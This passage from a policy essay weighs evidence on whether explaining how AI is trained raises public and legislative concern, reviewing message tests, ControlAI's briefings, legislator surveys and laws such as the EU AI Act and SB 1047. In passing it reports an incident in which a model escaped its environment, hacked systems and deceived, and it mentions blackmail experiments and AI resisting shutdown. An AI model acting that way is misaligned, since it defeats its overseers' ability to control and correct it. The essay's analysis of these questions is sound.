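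These are by far the largest effects in any of the tests, and the way Wilson asked the questions probably explains most of them. Participants gave no opinion before reading, so they had to judge how much the text had changed their views, right after reading something with an obvious purpose. Most people don't keep a precise record of their earlier opinions, and saying that a text had some effect is the polite answer. Twenty of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and family. In the AI Impacts survey, which asked for an estimate before and after, only 20% of people moved in the intended direction. The texts and questions differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests we should treat the 80% with a lot of caution.

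Wilson had no comparison group that read about another topic, such as AI in music production. If 60% of such a group had also said they now supported regulation more, the arguments would account for only about 20 of Wilson's 80 percentage points.

The 80% also isn't a gain in the number of supporters, because someone who already wanted strict rules could truthfully answer "much more supportive".

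The study's effect sizes (Cohen's *f* of 0.228 for concern and 0.176 for regulation) measure how much the four texts differed from each other. They come from a test comparing the texts. With four texts and 100 people, the formula is *f* = √(3*F*/96), where *F* is the result of that test. For concern, *F* was 1.67, which gives 0.228. Wilson takes the effect sizes as confirmation that reading the texts changed people's views, but they would be the same if every participant had exaggerated by an equal amount.

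One text, relevant to the black box argument, told readers that AI systems interpret goals literally, that the inner workings of language models are "inscrutable", and that we therefore don't know why chatbots have threatened users or invented scientific papers. It had the lowest average scores for both concern (1.24) and support for regulation (1.60). A story about people gradually losing control to AI had the highest, at 1.88 and 2.04. With only 25 readers per text, differences in concern this large would arise about 18% of the time even if all four texts worked equally well.

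The black box argument ranked near the bottom in two small tests run by people sympathetic to it. Even together, the results are weak evidence. Wilson's text also covered several other ideas, including why an AI system might resist being turned off, so it is a poor test of any single idea.

### Extinction against jobs and children

In a larger test, reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would get people to act. The team came from the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which works to engage the public on AI risk. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages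 and picked the most and the least compelling.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score and came last or second to last in most groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18), so this ranking is based on far more data than the one from AI Impacts.

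Forcing people to choose between messages stops them from rating everything highly, but one of the 18 would have come last even if all of them had been extremely persuasive. The test measured which messages people preferred, so it can't show whether any of them changed an opinion or led anyone to sign a petition. In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

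The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one of its three messages, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. The other two were picked as best and worst about equally often. With so few messages in a theme, one badly written message can easily lower the theme's score.

None of the themes was that developers don't understand AI, but the result is still relevant to Ruthenis's plan, which uses this lack of understanding to make people worry about powerful AI in general. If people find extinction remote, they may also find it remote when a campaigner explains it by describing how AI is trained. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives, but acknowledge that they haven't tested these explanations on messages about AI. They propose starting with harms people already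 care about and pressing for remedies that would also help against larger dangers, such as safety tests before release.

### Executives' warnings and a real incident

A vivid example might make the danger from AI seem less remote. In summer 2026, Engagious, a US research firm, played scripts about AI risk to separate focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) doesn't name a client or give the number of participants.

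The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Similarly, in the AI Impacts survey, the argument from expert opinion was the worst of all at raising estimates of the chance of extinction. Commenters on the survey said this was probably because the argument mentioned experts who put that chance at around 5%. The median participant had said 11%, so people who trusted the experts would have lowered their estimates.

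For the August groups, Engagious replaced the material about the executives with a description of the recent Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. In that incident, an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment it was running in, hacked outside systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that people who would earlier have dismissed catastrophic risk as scaremongering now found it plausible.

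This result gives some support to the idea that people would worry more if they knew how weakly developers control their systems. But the participants learned about a failure of control, not about how training works. Someone who believes that AI is programmed could hear the same story and conclude that a programmer had made a terrible mistake. The incident might even be more persuasive because listeners don't need to understand parameters to see that the model did something its developer hadn't wanted.

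We also can't be sure how much the incident contributed. The August script replaced a weak claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, and it included an admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood. Conversations on different days can also vary by chance. To isolate the incident's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear the script with or without it.

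Frightening examples may also reduce people's faith in testing, a common remedy for AI risk. Hou and colleagues asked their participants how far testing can make AI systems safe. All the groups started at similar levels, but the group who read about catastrophic risks, including an article on the blackmail experiments, averaged 1.85 afterwards on a five-point scale, compared with about 2.38 for everyone else. People who read that nobody fully understands language models were almost as confident in testing as those who read about recommendation systems (2.33 against 2.42). The alarming stories therefore seem to have lowered confidence more than the news about poor understanding did.

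### Support without fear

Engagious found that participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" to turn AI off in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
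- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

If that holds more widely, Ruthenis's fourth claim, that people who learn the truth will support regulation, may not depend on the third, that they will worry more. People can want a kill switch as a precaution, just as they can want a fire extinguisher without expecting a fire. Explaining how AI is trained might then matter to campaigners mainly for more drastic policies, such as a ban on superintelligence, which Engagious doesn't list.

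Conservatives were more willing to accept specific safeguards than "more regulation" in general, because they distrust bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. Asking only about "regulation" in a message test would miss both reactions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, so conservatives who dislike the word "regulation" don't necessarily oppose the idea.

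Focus groups can't establish how many people hold a view, and these groups heard a script that began with AI's current and future harms. Engagious also tested an optimistic script against regulation, with promises of advances in health, food production and the economy. Participants found many of its claims hard to believe, but Engagious calls the script's arguments weak, and a company lobbying against regulation would probably write better ones.

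Opponents have begun to challenge such tests. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a US technology policy think tank, accuses the polling firm Blue Rose Research of using leading questions and a false claim about job losses to find out which AI messages move voters towards Democrats. ITIF accepts that people's economic worries are real, but objects that such tests favour whatever persuades people, whether or not it is true. The exaggerated claim that nobody has any idea how AI works, for example, might do well in one.

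## What lawmakers understand, and what AI laws assume about control

Campaigners also take these arguments directly to lawmakers. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes the meetings she held with UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to stop companies from developing superintelligence. Just over a third of the parliamentarians were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

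She estimated that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for a simple task such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, so hardly any office has someone with time to study AI.

García Martínez doesn't report how many of these people thought that programmers write an AI system's behaviour, but she recommends telling politicians that "AI is grown, not built" and explaining how this differs from ordinary software. She recommends the phrase because it is easy to remember, and politicians who support a campaign need to explain it to colleagues and constituents in their own words.

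The surprise she describes came at a different point in the meeting, when she showed parliamentarians the list of people who had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. The signatories include the heads of the leading AI companies, and some parliamentarians were taken aback or even uncomfortable. She shows the list before she explains anything about the technology, because parliamentarians give little weight to a claim about extinction from a campaigner they have just met. She says this works well, although a similar appeal to executives' warnings failed with the conservatives in Engagious' focus groups.

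She also found it useful to bring newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often asked to keep. Another useful approach was to compare AI with bridges, drugs and aircraft, whose makers have to show that they are safe before they are used. Someone who thinks programmers wrote every answer ChatGPT gives could accept that comparison without changing their mind about how AI works.

### Why some of them weren't worried

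One parliamentarian told ControlAI that if a company were developing a system with unacceptable risks, "the board will stop it". This resembles Ruthenis's second claim, that people assume somebody has AI under control, but the parliamentarian was relying on company directors rather than engineers. Explaining how AI is trained would do little to change that belief. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm, and most people quickly admit that they don't.

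Other people had different reasons. A staffer considered ChatGPT "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Some people assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil before it could scheme against its developers. Others were resigned, and asked how anyone could manage powerful AI when governments hadn't even removed videos of suicides from the internet. García Martínez picked these examples to help other campaigners, so they don't show which reason is most common, but none of these reasons is a belief that programmers control what AI does.

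### How much the signatures prove

One in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met agreed to support ControlAI's campaign in public. They acknowledged the concern that AI could cause human extinction and called for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. She trusts their public support more than praise, because politicians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time. Such support is also better evidence than Wilson's pilot study, in which people only had to say that they had become more supportive.

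Andrea (2026), also of ControlAI, reports that the campaign had grown to more than 110 UK lawmakers by January 2026, and that about half of those the group briefs go on to support it. The group also drafted a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills like this one very rarely become law.

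Still, this is weak evidence about what lawmakers believe, and weaker evidence that learning how AI is made changes their minds. The estimate of how familiar they were with AI is a campaigner's impression. García Martínez met about 25 of the 650 MPs, and at first she looked specifically for parliamentarians interested in AI. People who accept a 45-minute briefing on the dangers of AI are also probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. ControlAI has an interest in reporting success, since Andrea's account of it ends with an appeal to donors.

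The bigger problem is that a single meeting could cover the signatories, opinion polls, other industries and how AI is grown, so nobody knows how many lawmakers would have signed after seeing only the list of names. The rise from a third to a half could mean the pitch improved, but signing is also easier once a hundred colleagues have done it.

ControlAI could test the explanation by leaving it out of half its briefings, chosen at random. If a third of lawmakers sign without it, and it raises that share by 10 percentage points, the rule of thumb for comparing two groups gives:

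16 × 0.33 × 0.67 / 0.10² ≈ 350 lawmakers in each group

That makes 700 altogether, which is more than the entire House of Commons.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports an experiment that presented AI to US state legislators in different ways. Narratives persuaded them as much as expert information did. An accurate account of how AI works may therefore be no more persuasive to lawmakers than a good story about how AI affects people.

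### Surveys of legislators

No published survey of legislators seems to include a question about whether programmers write an AI system's behaviour. Existing surveys mostly measure how informed politicians feel about AI, whether they use it and what they want to do about it.

For Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), YouGov questioned 108 UK MPs in May 2023. Only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, while 44% felt optimistic about it. The question about understanding did not cover how developers make AI.

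The most detailed survey is in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff. They emailed 7,355 US state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices, a response rate of about 2%. Staff could answer on a legislator's behalf. Of those who responded, 96% wanted AI to be managed carefully, and 65% thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. ChatGPT came out a year later, so most respondents probably wanted rules without having had language models explained to them.

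The questionnaire asked legislators how much they had heard about AI, but not how they thought it works. It also began by defining AI as able to perform tasks "without explicit human instructions". That definition is reasonable, but giving it before the first question partly corrects the belief that AI is programmed, so the survey couldn't have shown whether any legislators held that belief.

Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous poll that 40 Ohio legislators answered in March 2026. Most used AI in their work. Among Republicans, 40% wanted the states to regulate AI, 28% wanted the federal government to, 24% were undecided and 8% wanted no regulation. The percentages for the two parties are consistent with 25 Republicans and 15 Democrats, in which case the 8% would be two people. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State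 Mix of AI Regs* reports that 57% of the congressional aides surveyed wanted a mixture of federal and state rules. Neither poll seems to have tested respondents' knowledge of AI.

Members of Congress may use AI less than Ohio's legislators do. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) found more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who said they had never or rarely used it. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no" when asked about using AI. Exceptions include Representative Don Beyer, who went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning.

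Some of their colleagues find this absurd, but regular users in Searchlight's survey were no better than other people at knowing what a chatbot does with a question. Representative Frank Pallone, who doesn't think he has ever used AI, later argued for regulating it anyway: "You don't need to do drugs like heroin to know they should be regulated." He can support regulation without knowing how training works, though he might need that knowledge to judge whether a particular rule would work.

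### Who explains AI to them

*Artificial Intelligence Policies and Scientific Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures* (2026), from a policy centre at Rutgers University, finds that very few state legislators have any background in AI technology. It recommends putting more experts on legislative staff.

The Office of Technology Assessment wrote about 750 reports for congressional committees over 23 years, until Congress abolished it in the 1990s. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* argues that company briefings now fill much of the gap. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation says congressional staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. Several of the people García Martínez met told her that technology firms often lobby them about AI's benefits.

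Lawmakers' beliefs about control may therefore depend a lot on who spoke to them last. ControlAI tells them that developers don't really understand their systems, whereas Andreessen Horowitz told the UK Parliament that the black box problem was solved. A politician with no technical staff has little basis for choosing between these claims.

### A black box that disclosure can open

Lawmakers also use the term "black box" for a system whose workings are hidden from outsiders, even if its developers understand it. In 2019 Idaho became the first US state to pass a law on the use of AI in pretrial risk assessment, which helps courts decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In the debate, as Jacobson and colleagues describe it, the bill's Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, complained that there was "no way to know how much weight is placed on a given factor" and wanted to see inside the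 black box. A bail industry supporter of the bill blamed trade secrets.

The legislature responded by opening the documents behind these tools to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. That works if a tool adds up a few weighted factors, as a small spam filter does. Publishing a large language model's parameters would end the secrecy, but a defendant still couldn't learn from them why the model had given a particular answer.

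The original bill also required proof that the tools were free of bias. Legislators argued over whether anyone could prove this, and dropped the requirement. The amended bill then passed unanimously. Later AI laws raise the same question of what a developer could demonstrate.

### The EU's definition of AI

The wording of a law is poor evidence of what its drafters think about training. Lawmakers can require a result from an AI system without believing that somebody wrote the behaviour, just as they can ban the sale of milk with dangerous bacteria in it without believing that dairies add the bacteria. It is more useful to ask whether a developer would have to steer the system beforehand, correct it afterwards or stop it to comply.

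The European Union's AI Act comes closest to writing into law the difference between hand-written and trained software. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that, for "explicit or implicit objectives", "infers, from the input it receives, how to ..." such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the definition shouldn't cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons" (human beings), so a payroll program would fall outside it.

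The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give a spam filter trained on labelled emails as an example of an AI system. Under the guidelines, a system's objectives can be explicit or implicit. Developers encode explicit objectives directly, such as a score for the system to maximise. People can only deduce implicit objectives from how the system behaves or from its underlying assumptions. These objectives "may arise from the training data", which is nearly the opposite of the belief that AI is programmed.

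But the Act doesn't separate written systems from trained ones exactly. The Commission also counts as AI early expert systems for medical diagnosis, in which programmers encoded doctors' knowledge so the system could draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms. People wrote the rules in those systems, so it isn't obvious why the recital doesn't exclude them. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) argued that the draft guidelines magnified the recital's contradictions on this point and that their examples lacked an obvious logic.

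ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* objects that some simple systems fall outside the definition even though they use machine learning. An email filter that learns one weight for the word "lottery" is hard to classify. It trains on labelled emails, like the Commission's own example, but it uses logistic regression, and the guidelines exclude some systems that rely on that method. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

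The definition only determines which systems the rest of the Act applies to, so it doesn't require any kind of control. Chatbots almost certainly meet it, because the guidelines mention language models that learn to predict the next token. Someone who believed that programmers had written all of a chatbot's rules could read the recital and wrongly conclude that the Act doesn't apply to the chatbot.

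### Neutral models for the US government

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, sets conditions for the language models that US agencies buy. It addresses how developers steer a model before it is used. They must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

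A developer can "encode" a political judgement in a model through fine-tuning or a system prompt, as DeepSeek's refusals show, though the word can suggest programming. The word "intentionally" matters more. If a model describes one party's tax plan more warmly than the other's because of the articles it trained on, nobody encoded that on purpose, so it wouldn't break this part of the order.

It might break another part of the order, which states that models shall be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". This requires a result, whatever the developer intended. The order allows vendors to show what judgements they have built in by disclosing material such as system prompts, specifications and test results. But tests cover only the questions somebody asked, so no company can demonstrate that a model will be neutral on every political question, even if everyone agreed on what neutral means. The order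 also directs the officials who write the detailed guidance to account for technical limitations, which leaves some room for imperfect results.

### California's shutdown requirement

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required a developer, before training one of the very large models it covered, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant halting the training, the model itself and any modified versions, as long as the developer controlled them.

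A shutdown capability is the easiest of the requirements discussed here to show compliance with. A developer could run a drill in front of an inspector and time it. Nobody would need to understand the model's parameters or know whether programmers wrote its behaviour or training produced it. Politicians can therefore demand a shutdown capability without taking a position on how AI works, just as Engagious' participants supported a kill switch whether or not they feared catastrophe.

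The bill's limit to models "controlled by a developer" was realistic, but it meant that a successful drill would not have tested copies that other people had downloaded. Nor would it have tested whether anyone would notice trouble in time. The bill partly addressed this by requiring developers to describe in advance when they would shut a model down. It also required them to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Switching off a model that a hospital depends on, for example, may be technically simple but still a hard decision.

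### Liability for what nobody intended

Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This rule fits what is known about training fairly well, because it allows for a model doing something its developer never wanted. But it doesn't depend on how models are trained, since hand-written software also does things its programmers didn't intend.

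Liability gives a developer a financial reason to improve all three kinds of control and lets it choose how, but doesn't strictly require any of them. The developer's defence depends on the standard a court applies. Under a negligence standard, it could use records of how it trained, tested and monitored the model to argue that it had taken reasonable care. It might also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did.

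Strict liability would remove that excuse, because the developer would have to pay for the harm however careful it had been. Many places already apply this rule to people who keep dangerous wild animals. If a tiger escapes and injures a neighbour, the owner has to pay even if nobody trained the tiger to attack.
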